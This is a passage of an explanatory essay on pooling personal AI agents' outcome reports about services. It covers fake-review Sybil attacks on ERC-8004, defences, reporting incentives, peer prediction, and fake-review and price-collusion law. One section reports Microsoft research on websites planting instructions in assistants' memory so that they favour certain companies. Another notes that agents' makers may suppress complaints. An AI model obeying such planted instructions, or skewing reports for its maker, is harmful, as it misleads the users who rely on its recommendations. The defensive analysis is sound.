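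These figures are a poor guide to how many people would cheat in an established market, because hardly anyone was using this one. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David), a separate study of Ethereum up to 9 June, found that about 95% of registered agents had no clients. Real customers would lower the share of fakes, though they would also make cheating more profitable.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a unit and a range for each kind of score, and hide agents that don't work. They would replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, cap each reviewer's influence, and count accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. They also want feedback to refer to a verifiable transaction, and the cost of influencing a score to rise with the value at stake.

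Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind *ERC-8004* and revised their paper after receiving the team's comments, but they don't report what the team said. An earlier draft of the standard already acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and the team expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those systems don't yet exist.

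### Proof of a purchase

One defence is to accept reports only from people who paid for the service. Under ERC-8004, reviewers can attach a proof of payment, but nobody checks it. Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the feedback on Base with a claimed proof of payment, and the same share of feedback with no evidence. They propose checking that the rated agent received the payment before the review appeared.

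Even a genuine payment is weak evidence if the firm is paying itself. Suppose Practice 7 in the hypothetical town wants to raise its recovery rate from 62% to 72%. It has 31 recoveries among 50 real patients, so it needs 18 fake patients who all report recovering. Each pays $360 for a course of treatment, but the money returns to the practice, which loses only the card fees. At 3%, the fees for all 18 total about $194, less than the practice earns from one real patient.

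Requiring proof of purchase makes false complaints much more expensive. To lower a rival's reported recovery rate from 62% to 52%, Practice 7 would need about ten fake patients to report that they hadn't recovered. They would have to pay the rival $3,600 and attend 60 appointments. Proof of purchase therefore protects well against false complaints about services like this one, but poorly against false praise.

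Treating proof of payment as a sign of credibility can skew a pool of outcome data in favour of the rich. CryptoSlate warns that it would make big spenders look trustworthy. A pool could avoid this by counting each customer once, however much they spend, but that requires identifying the customers.

### One person, one report

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, to become harder to detect because AI agents can imitate people well. Requiring a login doesn't help much, since someone whose account is banned can open another.

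A stronger defence is proof of personhood, which lets people show that they are unique human beings. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises and gives them an app that can prove they are unique. Shahidi and colleagues think such systems can prevent Sybil attacks while preserving privacy, but only if very many people join. A pool that required an iris scan today would lose most of its honest reporters.

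Personhood checks might also let agents protect their users with a new pseudonym for every report without opening the pool to Sybil attacks. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), a proposal for adding privacy to ERC-8004, suggests a way to do this. A trusted issuer gives each user a secret credential. To report on Practice 7, the agent combines this secret with a code for the occasion to produce a number, and proves mathematically that the number comes from a valid credential. A second report from the same user on that occasion would produce the same number, so the system would reject it. The number is different on other occasions, so nobody can connect the user's reports.

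The proposal leaves some difficult problems open. A few issuers could end up deciding who may report, and an issuer that kept records could work out who the users were. Complete anonymity also protects people who abuse the system. The proposal does not settle whether a committee of trustees should be able to unmask them, or how to choose such a committee without giving it too much power.

A personhood check prevents one person from posing as a thousand reporters. A practice could still pay real people to lie, but it would have to recruit them one by one, and any of them might reveal the scheme. A data cooperative could provide much the same protection without new technology by checking each member's identity when they join.

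### Deposits

A pool could also require a deposit from each reporter and keep it if the reporter cheats. If the deposit were $20, posing as 50 patients would tie up $1,000. But honest patients would have to put down the deposit too, and they gain nothing from reporting.

Sellers have more reason to accept a deposit, because a good reputation brings them business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller's agent that can keep working honestly or steal its customers' money and start again under a new name. Suppose the agent handles $1,000 of orders per period. It earns a 10% fee if it is honest, but it could steal 60% of the money, and a new identity would cost $100. For simplicity, good work costs the agent nothing.

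The agent then chooses between $100 from honesty and $500 from theft. If it values next period's income at 90% of income now, an endless stream of $100 payments is worth $1,000 to it, so honesty can still be the better choice. Theft is better only if the new identity's future earnings, valued as of next period, are worth more than about $556, since 500 + 0.9 × 556 is about 1,000. Whether reputation keeps the agent honest therefore depends on how quickly the agent can rebuild one.

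A deposit can make theft unattractive even to an agent that ignores the future. As a share of the money handled, it has to be at least

$$\frac{\theta - f - \kappa/v}{1-a}$$

Here θ is the share the agent could steal, *f* is its fee, κ is the cost of starting again, *v* is the amount it handles and *a* is the cost of tying up each dollar. With *a* at 5%, the deposit must be 0.42 of *v*, or about $421. The agent would then make $79 whether it steals (600 − 421 − 100) or stays honest (100 − 21).

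Gatta and colleagues also show that a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. A highly rated agent has more future income to lose, but customers also trust it with more money, and under some conditions the gain from stealing that money grows more than the loss of future income. A pool that sends everyone to the top-rated seller may therefore create the opportunity for a large theft. Raising the deposit as orders increase would counter this, but would also make honest business more expensive.

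Somebody still has to decide whether a seller has cheated. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion pointed out that for most applications, a deposit gives too little security without a way to verify claims and settle disputes. An arbitrator can check whether a parcel arrived, but may have no way to check a patient's report on whether their knee has improved.

### Making reporters earn their influence

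An agent can instead ignore new reporters until they have proved useful. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami worked out how to do this in *The Influence Limiter* (2007). Each reporter starts with a tiny reputation *R*. If a report would change a prediction from *p* to *r*, the system moves the prediction only a fraction *R* of the way, or all the way once *R* reaches 1. When the user later tries the option, the system compares both predictions with the result *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

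$$R \leftarrow R + \min(1,R)\,\big[(y-p)^2-(y-r)^2\big]$$

Suppose the current prediction is 0.5 and a reporter with a reputation of 0.01 says 0.8. The prediction rises only to 0.503. If the option turns out well, the reporter's squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the current prediction, so its reputation grows by 21%, to 0.0121. After 25 such successes in a row, the reporter has full influence.

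A reporter loses reputation at least as fast as it does damage, so its lifetime harm can't exceed the good it has done plus its starting reputation. This limit also applies to reporters who behave well for months and then start lying. If every reporter starts with a reputation of 0.0001, a thousand fake reporters can together add at most 0.1 to the user's total squared error, which is less than the expected error from predicting a single coin toss. An honest reporter would then need 49 successes in a row instead of 25. Resnick and Sami later proved that any system with this kind of guarantee must lose some honest information.

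The guarantee holds because the system checks reports against the user's own experience. If it used strangers' outcomes instead, fake reporters could confirm one another's lies. An agent that records twenty outcomes a week could learn within months whose restaurant reports to trust. But this defence is weakest where people most need pooled reports. Someone with a first knee injury, for example, has no outcomes of their own to check physiotherapy reports against.

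### How one false number moves an average

Federated learning normally averages the numbers that agents send, and a single attacker can ruin that average. A trimmed mean discards extreme values before averaging. For example, if five agents send values for the weight that the model gives to recent surgery, the trimmed mean discards the highest and the lowest and averages the other three.

| Values sent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
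|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, **10** | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, **10**, **10** | 4.07 | 0.15 | 3.42 |
| 0.10, 0.12, **10**, **10**, **10** | 6.04 | 10 | 6.71 |

One false value makes the mean 14 times as large but leaves the median unchanged. A trimmed mean becomes unreliable once there are more false values than it discards, and the median once they are a majority. Neither would have corrected the scores on Base, because 92.6% of the feedback there came from flagged reviewers.

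Dong Yin and colleagues showed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) that models trained with medians or trimmed means can be nearly as accurate as theory allows when some participants are malicious. They assumed that all honest participants had similar data. In a pool of patients, these methods discount unusual values whether they come from an attacker or from someone with a rare condition.

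Attackers can also get past defences against false reports by telling smaller lies. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Gilad Baruch and colleagues had attackers send values within the normal spread of honest ones. With 20% of participants corrupted, this halved the accuracy of an image-recognition model despite the defences.

Medians are of little use for yes-or-no outcomes because they show only the majority's answer. The median would be "yes" both for a practice that healed 26 of 50 patients and for one that healed 49. A plain average is much safer for these outcomes than for ones with no upper limit. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, so one false answer among 50 changes the recovery rate by at most two percentage points.

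### Lies that secure aggregation hides

That limit holds only if someone checks that each answer is 0 or 1. Secure aggregation makes this harder, because the server can't read individual answers. If one of Practice 7's 31 recovered patients sent a 5 instead of a 1, the total would be 35, which would look normal. The server couldn't take a median either, since that requires comparing individual values.

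Cryptographers have found ways to check a number without revealing it. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) splits each user's answer between two or more servers, along with a proof that the answer is within the allowed range. The servers can verify the proof together, but can read the answer only if they all collude. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) adds similar checks to secure aggregation with a single server. A sealed enclave like Google's could run more complicated checks, including medians, because the program inside it can read individual values.

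These methods can reject an invalid value such as 5, but they can't detect a 1 that should have been a 0. They work best when each person can submit only one report, so that each liar can change a count by only one.

Adding noise on users' own devices lets a false report distort the results slightly more. With ε at 1, an agent that skips the randomising step and always sends "yes" counts as about 1.6 recoveries once the server corrects for the noise. This doesn't happen if a trusted server adds the noise itself.

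### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Free text gives an attacker a more direct route, because a language model may follow instructions in what it reads. Cairn's rubric therefore scores any service 0.0 if its output contains orders for the agent. This may not always work, because the small model that applies the rubric reads the same text, and Chard and colleagues note that short phrases can sway such judges. A report made up only of fixed fields leaves no room for instructions.

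Companies have already tried to bias AI assistants in their favour. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes websites with a button offering to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance.

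Microsoft counted attempts, which doesn't show how often an assistant's recommendations changed, and it said some of the tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. But the companies were ordinary businesses looking for customers, and they didn't need a pool of shared outcome data to try to influence assistants. An agent that shares nothing still reads web pages, and a planted preference can stay in its memory long after the user has forgotten clicking the button.

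## Whether agents would report honestly and often enough

Most patients have no reason to lie about their physiotherapist, but they have little reason to report at all. A patient whose knee has healed has already chosen a physiotherapist, so the report helps only other people. Economists call this a public good, because everyone can use it whether or not they helped to supply it. Suppose a patient would pay 50 cents to avoid answering the agent's question, and the answer is worth five cents to each of the next 50 patients. The answer is worth $2.50 to them in total, but a patient who considers only their own interests won't give it.

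An honest report can even harm the user whose agent makes it. If Practice 7 is excellent and nearly full, praising it makes the patient's next appointment there harder to get. An agent that served only its user might therefore avoid reporting on the best practices.

### What people leave out of reviews

Many people write reviews without being paid, but their reviews are too positive. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's finding that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and a seller at the tenth percentile still had 98.2%. Nosko and Tadelis suspected that unhappy buyers often left no feedback, so in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) they divided each seller's positive feedback by all of the seller's sales, including those that got no feedback. Two sellers who each have 99 positive reviews and one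 negative both score 99% on the usual measure, but if one made 120 sales and the other 200, they score 82.5% and 49.5% on the new one. The median seller scored about 67%. When eBay used the new measure to rank search results for some buyers, those buyers were more likely to come back.

Some people stay silent because they fear retaliation. Airbnb's guests and hosts review each other, and until 2014 either could read the other's review before writing their own. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment in which Airbnb hid some reviews until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests wrote 12% more reviews with negative text, but gave 31% fewer one-star ratings because they could no longer retaliate against a critical host. The share of guests'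 ratings with five stars fell only from 74% to 73%, and Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that guests became better at avoiding poor hosts. On eBay, by contrast, Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved when the company stopped sellers from retaliating against critical buyers.

Ratings inflated out of kindness are harder to prevent. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where the share of workers with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. They estimate that more than half of the rise in scores came from employers lowering their standards. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. For ten months the platform also asked employers for a score that nobody else would see. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that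 worker four or more stars.

The platform then began to publish averages of the private scores, in batches, so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising at once, although the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Since the workers couldn't retaliate, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers gave higher scores because they didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. A pool that relies on secure aggregation to make patients candid could have the same problem. Masks and noise would hide a patient's answer from the therapist, but a patient who likes the therapist would still know that a "no" could lose the therapist business.

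Paying people to report also has a mixed record. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analysed an experiment on Airbnb homes that had no reviews yet. Airbnb sent guests who hadn't written a review about eight or nine days after leaving either a plain reminder or one offering a $25 coupon. The coupon raised the share who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars, so the guests who reviewed only because of the coupon gave slightly lower ratings than the rest.

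The extra reviews didn't help the market. Homes in the coupon group sold no more nights, and by some measures later guests were a worse match for them. Fradkin and Holtz say this was mainly because other reviews soon arrived anyway, and because Airbnb showed no rating until a home had three reviews, then rounded the average to the nearest half star. An additional report should be more useful for a practice that treats one patient a week in a pool that publishes exact rates, since neither reason would apply.

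### When reporting takes no effort

Agents can do most of the work of reporting. Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* describes a prototype in which a customer might tell an agent that a shop's packaging was hard to recycle. The agent turns the remark into the fields that the shop's support system expects, asks for any missing details and sends the result to the shop. The prototype doesn't send feedback to other people's agents, but an agent could fill in a pool's form in the same way.

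Shahidi and colleagues warn that actions such as posts, likes and job applications become less informative when they take little effort. Once agents produce them in bulk, platforms may have to charge for them. This argument applies only partly to reviews. Someone who spends 20 minutes writing about a hotel must have felt strongly about it, while an agent's report doesn't show how strongly its user felt. But readers need that information mainly because most guests don't write reviews. If agents reported every stay, a pool could count the good and bad ones. Charging for each report would discourage spam, but it would also discourage agents from reporting every stay.

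The agent still has to find out how things went. It can see a refund or a cancelled booking, but only the patient knows how the knee is doing, and people often ignore even easy questions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied 15,000 users of OpenHands, a coding agent that asked for a rating of one to five stars in the chat window whenever it finished a piece of work. Users rated only about 5% of interactions.

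### Guessing whether the user is satisfied

An agent could fill the gaps by guessing. Chen and colleagues had three language models read OpenHands sessions and predict the user's rating. The predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.14 to 0.23) and tended to be lower. Simpler statistical models reached 0.24 to 0.29 using features such as the user's tone and whether the session ended with new code added to the project.

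A personal agent has the advantage of knowing its user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's guesses with the scores that 90 people in China gave an assistant's replies on tasks such as planning a trip. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.21, depending on the instructions, when the model had no information about the person. It rose to 0.36 when the model had a summary of how the same person had rated other conversations. A stronger model reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 people, which still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the scores. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which parts of a personalised research report its user would like, and did no better than always giving the more common answer.

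Other tests look more encouraging because they compare models' judgments with those of outside observers, not the users themselves. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked raters which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. Language models agreed with the raters 59% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another only 47% of the time. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), the researchers' own checks matched a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases.

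Most of these tests used small or outdated models, so today's agents may guess better. But an agent that guessed satisfaction perfectly could still be wrong about the outcome. *GAUGE* (2026) examined conversations in which an agent had a task to complete for a simulated user. The agent failed in 57.5% of the conversations that a human panel rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave no information about whether it had succeeded.

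Wrong guesses make good and bad practices look more alike. Suppose agents guess wrong for one patient in five, both among those who recovered and among those who didn't. A practice that heals 60% of its patients then appears to heal 56%, and one that heals 40% appears to heal 44%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The operator can correct for this if it knows the error rate, as it does when agents add random noise on purpose, but here it would have to estimate the rate. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes about the same kinds of patient, and collecting more of their reports won't cancel those out. An agent that chose the practice also has a conflict of interest, because it is judging its own choice. Agents should at least label each report as based on the user's answer, a record such as a refund, or a guess.

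### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Offering a coupon gets more people to answer, but they receive the same coupon whether their answer is true or invented, and the operator can't examine anyone's knee to check. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed addressing this problem with peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts the report of another, randomly chosen person.

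Suppose everyone knows that a practice is equally likely to be good, in which case it helps 80% of patients, or bad, in which case it helps 40%. Before anyone reports, a patient's chance of recovery is 60%. A patient who recovers has some evidence that the practice is good. The chance of that rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance that another patient recovers is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.4 = 0.667$$

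For a patient who doesn't recover, the chance that the practice is good falls to 1/4, and the chance that another patient recovers is 0.5. The operator therefore treats a report of "success" as a prediction *q* of 0.667 and a report of "failure" as a prediction of 0.5. It then looks at the other patient's report *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and pays 1 − (*y* − *q*)². On average, the patient earns:

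| Situation | Pay for reporting "success" | Pay for reporting "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient recovered, others are honest | 0.778 | 0.750 |
| Patient didn't recover, others are honest | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| Everyone else always says "success" | 0.889 | 0.750 |

If the others are honest, an agent earns most by reporting honestly, whatever happened to the knee, and the operator never needs to learn the truth. But the reward for honesty is only 0.028. If payments were in dollars, Practice 7 could buy a false report of recovery for three cents. To outweigh a $1 bribe, the operator would have to multiply every payment by 36. It could then deduct $20 from each payment without changing the incentives or making any agent owe money, but an honest report would still cost it $7.60 on average. Agents would also have little reason to ask their users what happened. Under the original payments, an agent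 that always reported "success" without asking would earn 0.756 on average, compared with 0.767 for an honest one.

The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. If all reporters always say "success", each earns 0.889, more than any of them could earn by reporting honestly, and a patient who truthfully reported a failure would lose money. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes in peer prediction, and that uninformative ones can pay at least as well. Patients would find it hard to organise this, but agents might not need to, since a few companies' models run most of them and copies of one model may independently settle on the same profitable answer.

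Later designs fix some of these problems. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes (2012) had reporters also predict what others would say. Their method works with only a few reporters, and the operator doesn't need to know the odds in advance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) removed the reward for blind agreement. In a simple version of their scheme, two reporters earn 1 if they agree about the same practice, but lose 1 if one's report on that practice matches the other's report on a different one. Reporters who always say "success" therefore earn 1 − 1 = 0. With the odds above, honest reporters agree 60% of the time about the same practice and 52% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08 on average.

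Even this scheme fails if agents can all base their reports on something other than outcomes. Suppose every agent reports "success" for practices in the first half of the alphabet and "failure" for the rest. Their reports always match for the same practice and match about half the time for different ones, so they earn about 0.5, six times as much as honest reporters. Agents could use a practice's existing star rating in the same way, without asking any patients. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown studied this weakness in 2016 and found that an operator may do better to check a few reports against a trusted source and pay reporters only according to those checks. For the town, that could mean having an independent physiotherapist examine a few volunteers.

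Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to written answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models. One model predicts a second model's answer with and without seeing a third's. A pool could reward text by how much it improves such predictions, but if agents all wrote from the same star rating, their reports would still predict one another well.

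### What the agent's maker gains

The company behind an agent decides what the agent reports, and its interests may differ from those of the user and of others who rely on the pooled data. Shahidi and colleagues expect that advertising may pay for some agents, and that agents run by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. Such a company could leave out complaints about sellers that pay it a commission. Users would rarely notice, because each sees only their own purchases. An auditor could check for missing complaints by comparing the refunds that agents obtained with the complaints they reported.

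A large company may prefer not to share reports. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agent providers can use proprietary data to stand out from their rivals. Suppose one company's agents serve 800 of the town's 1,000 users and another's serve 200. The larger company has 40 outcomes for each practice and the smaller has 10. If half of all patients recover, the larger company's estimate of a practice's recovery rate would typically be off by 0.079 through chance alone, and the smaller company's by 0.158. Pooling their reports would reduce both errors to 0.071. The larger company's estimates would become only slightly more accurate, and it would lose its lead over the smaller company.

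Researchers in federated learning have studied the same problem among firms that train a model together. Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Wenshuo Guo and Michael Jordan show in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) that if everyone receives the same model, only the participant that can collect data most cheaply may contribute, while the others benefit without contributing. They propose giving each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data that participant supplied. The pool could similarly give exact recovery rates to companies that report every outcome and approximate rates to companies that report few.

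Limiting access to those who share data suits companies better than patients. Someone with a first knee injury has no outcomes to contribute yet, but needs the pool most. In Europe, withholding good advice from patients who won't share health data could also mean that those who agreed did not consent freely. Any scheme that gives participants more for submitting more reports also gives them a reason to invent some, so it needs the same checks as paying for reports.

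### When an agent's report is a fake review

American and British law both forbid fake reviews, but neither forbids a review merely because software wrote it. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bars businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. Star ratings without text count as reviews. A patient whose agent truthfully reports a recovery doesn't break the rule, but a practice that had an agent invent 18 recovered patients would. The rule also bars businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, but it doesn't address paying for agreement between reports, as peer prediction does.

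The duties of the company that makes the agent are less clear. In 2024 the commission brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could turn a few words into a detailed review containing claims the user had never made. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service, but the commission set the order aside in December 2025 under new leadership.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on reviews took effect in April 2025, defines a fake review as one that is presented as based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. It also bans hiding that someone was paid for a review, so a pool that rewarded reporters would have to disclose the rewards. Businesses that publish reviews, or scores based on them, must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, and the regulator can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

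Under the British definition, a pool that presented an agent's guess as the patient's own verdict could be publishing a fake review, even if nobody meant to deceive. Suppose a patient stops booking appointments and the agent reports "better after eight weeks: yes". The patient did have the treatment, but the "yes" doesn't come from anything they experienced or said. Labelling the report as the agent's guess would probably avoid this, because the pool would no longer be presenting it as the patient's experience.

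## Whether sharing helps sellers collude or shuts people out

A report about a practice may include what the patient paid. If anyone can read the pool, rival practices can see that price and may use it to keep their own prices high. Agents that all rely on the same reports could also shut out new businesses, or people with one bad report.

### A price cut that the rival sees

Suppose a small town has only two physiotherapy practices, and each treats ten patients a month. A course of treatment costs a practice $240 to provide. Both charge $360, so each makes a profit of $1,200 a month. They have never discussed prices, but both know they would earn less if they competed.

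One practice considers quietly lowering its price to $330. It would earn only $90 per patient, but if six of its rival's patients switched, it would treat 16 and earn $1,440, a gain of $240 a month. Once the rival noticed, it would match the price and win its patients back. Each practice would then earn $900 a month, which is $300 less than before the cut. The result over a year depends on how long the cut stays secret:

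| When the rival notices | Gain before | Loss after | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $0 | $3,600 | −$3,600 |
| After one month | $240 | $3,300 | −$3,060 |
| After six months | $1,440 | $1,800 | −$360 |
| After nine months | $2,160 | $900 | +$1,260 |

The price cut pays only if it stays secret for about seven months. If patients' agents publish every price within a day, it never pays, and both practices can keep charging $360 without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

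A pool can also make price cuts more attractive, because agents that learn of a cut send more patients to the cheaper practice. If only patients' agents could read the pool and all ten of the rival's patients switched, the practice would gain $600 a month. The cut would then be profitable if the rival took more than four months to notice. The effect on prices therefore depends on whether customers or rivals make more use of the information.

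### What happened when prices became public

Danish builders used to buy ready-mixed concrete at large, confidential discounts. In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what 18 plants actually charged for two grades, hoping buyers would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades rose 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2%. Around the city of Aarhus, prices rose 20 to 25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Plants there had charged up to 30% more or less than the average, and these gaps shrank to about 2 to 4%.

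Rising demand or costs are unlikely explanations, since the industry had plenty of spare capacity and cement had become cheaper. But Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before publication or from regions where the authority published nothing, so their evidence is weaker than it would be with such a comparison. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

The industry couldn't easily have collected these figures itself, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its competitors. Customers' agents have no such reason, so sellers might trust the agents' pooled reports more than any data they could collect themselves.

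In 2012, Chile began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a government website within 15 minutes of any change. Regions joined in stages, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) uses this to compare stations before and after their prices went online. Margins rose by 9% on average. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most often for prices on a smartphone app.

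Germany introduced a similar rule in 2013. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and estimated that the rule lowered petrol prices by 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8%. After five months the effect settled at between 1 and 2%. These are large changes because, according to Montag, stations' margins were only about 10 cents a litre. The big oil companies already made their stations check nearby rivals' prices several times a day, so the new system gave sellers little new information but gave drivers a lot. Prices fell less for diesel, whose buyers drive more and were already better informed. The published version, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), adds that disclosure works better when there are many sellers.

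Buyers can benefit from published data even if few of them look at it. *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2019) found that prices in Israeli supermarkets fell by 4 to 5% after the chains had to publish them online, relative to comparison groups such as the same products in exempt corner shops. Hardly anyone used the price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data for price surveys, which discount chains quoted in their advertisements.

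Personal agents should make disclosure more likely to lower prices where sellers post them openly, because rivals can already see those prices and an agent can compare them all in seconds. Negotiated prices are more like the Danish discounts. If Muse gets its user's phone bill lowered and publishes the new price, every other customer's agent can ask for the same deal, and the phone company may stop offering it to anyone.

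A short trial might miss the harm because sellers can take years to learn to coordinate. Luco cites a study of Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices and took twelve years to learn to coordinate through that system, though pricing software might learn faster.

### What competition law forbids

Exchanging information can break competition law even if nobody has agreed on a price. In 2023 the US government sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed reports. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the authorities usually treat such exchanges as evidence of a hidden agreement and have rarely challenged the exchange itself.

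According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the reports showed each processor how its price for a product compared with the national average and how much more it could earn by charging that average. Chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low as to lower one that looked high. The government's expert estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when processors stopped taking part. These figures come from one side of a case that settled before trial.

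The settlement proposed in May 2026 would ban Agri Stats' sales reports. Any other information Agri Stats gave processors would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and the company would have to offer most of its reports to buyers too. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the settlement a "slap on the wrist".

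The Justice Department considers an exchange more dangerous if the information is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent, reliable and available to only one side of the market. An open pool that included prices would have the first four features. Both buyers and sellers could see it, but Danish builders could also read the published concrete prices, and that didn't protect them.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms can exchange information unlawfully through a platform, an algorithm or their own customers. But a breach still requires some form of coordination between firms, and the guidelines say that information made public for legitimate reasons is usually not commercially sensitive. A practice that only reads what patients' agents publish and sets its own prices is therefore probably acting lawfully, even if the pool keeps prices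 high. An operator that sold practices reports on one another's prices would run a much greater legal risk. The town's cooperative would come closer to doing this if it added prices to the figures it sells to practices.

### Making a pool less useful to sellers

The simplest precaution is to leave prices out of the pool. An agent can learn a price by asking the practice, but only earlier patients know whether the treatment worked. The pool could still record whether the final bill matched the quote, which would expose hidden charges without showing what anyone paid. But agents would not see which discounts other people had obtained.

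Sharing averages is safer than sharing individual prices, unless there are only two practices, since each can then use its own price to work out the other's. The European Commission also warns that in a market with very few firms, an average can reveal that a firm has cut prices, which may be enough to start a price war.

Delay helps only if it is long compared with the time between price changes. The Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical in past cases. In the two-practice example, a seven-month delay would make a secret price cut worthwhile again, but patients would then see prices that might no longer apply.

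An operator could instead try to keep sellers out, though a practice's employee could join as a patient. Excluding only some sellers may backfire. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol retailers that shared detailed price data until a legal settlement cut one of them off. Price competition then weakened, because the firm that could no longer watch its rivals' prices was in effect committed to its own prices.

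### Buyers who act together

Shared reports can also strengthen buyers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could draw on millions of past transactions, giving someone who buys a home once a decade the negotiating power of a frequent buyer. Agents could also bargain as a group, as a cooperative might for its members. For example, the agents of 200 patients could offer Practice 7 their business in return for sessions at $50 instead of $60, and the practice could accept or refuse.

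If many agents read that Practice 7 charges for appointments it cancelled itself, and each separately decides to go elsewhere, that is ordinary competition. It becomes a boycott if the buyers agree to stay away. European competition law applies to businesses, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *FENIN* (2006) that buying goods for a non-economic purpose isn't a business activity. Patients who buy treatment for themselves should therefore be free to boycott a practice together. But the companies that make their agents are businesses, so if Meta and OpenAI agreed that their agents would avoid a practice until it lowered its prices, they would probably need to justify the agreement under that law.

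American law is less clear. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black customers demanding civil rights. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers who refused court-appointed work until their pay rose. Neither case involved customers boycotting only to get a lower price. Agents would face less legal risk if they shared reports and negotiated group discounts but left each user to decide whether to book.

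### New practices and difficult patients

Agents that follow the pool may never try a new practice, or may abandon a good one after an early failure, so the pool's operator could reserve some patients for newcomers. If 50 of the original town's 1,000 patients went to unproven practices, five newcomers could each get ten reports. But if the newcomers healed 50% of their patients and the best established practices healed 65%, seven or eight fewer of those 50 patients would recover.

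A loyal agent couldn't accept the risk of trying a new practice without asking its user. A new practice could charge less to make the risk worthwhile, but a bad practice could then keep reopening under new names to attract more trial patients. Checking who owns each practice would prevent some of this, but it would also mean more paperwork for honest newcomers.

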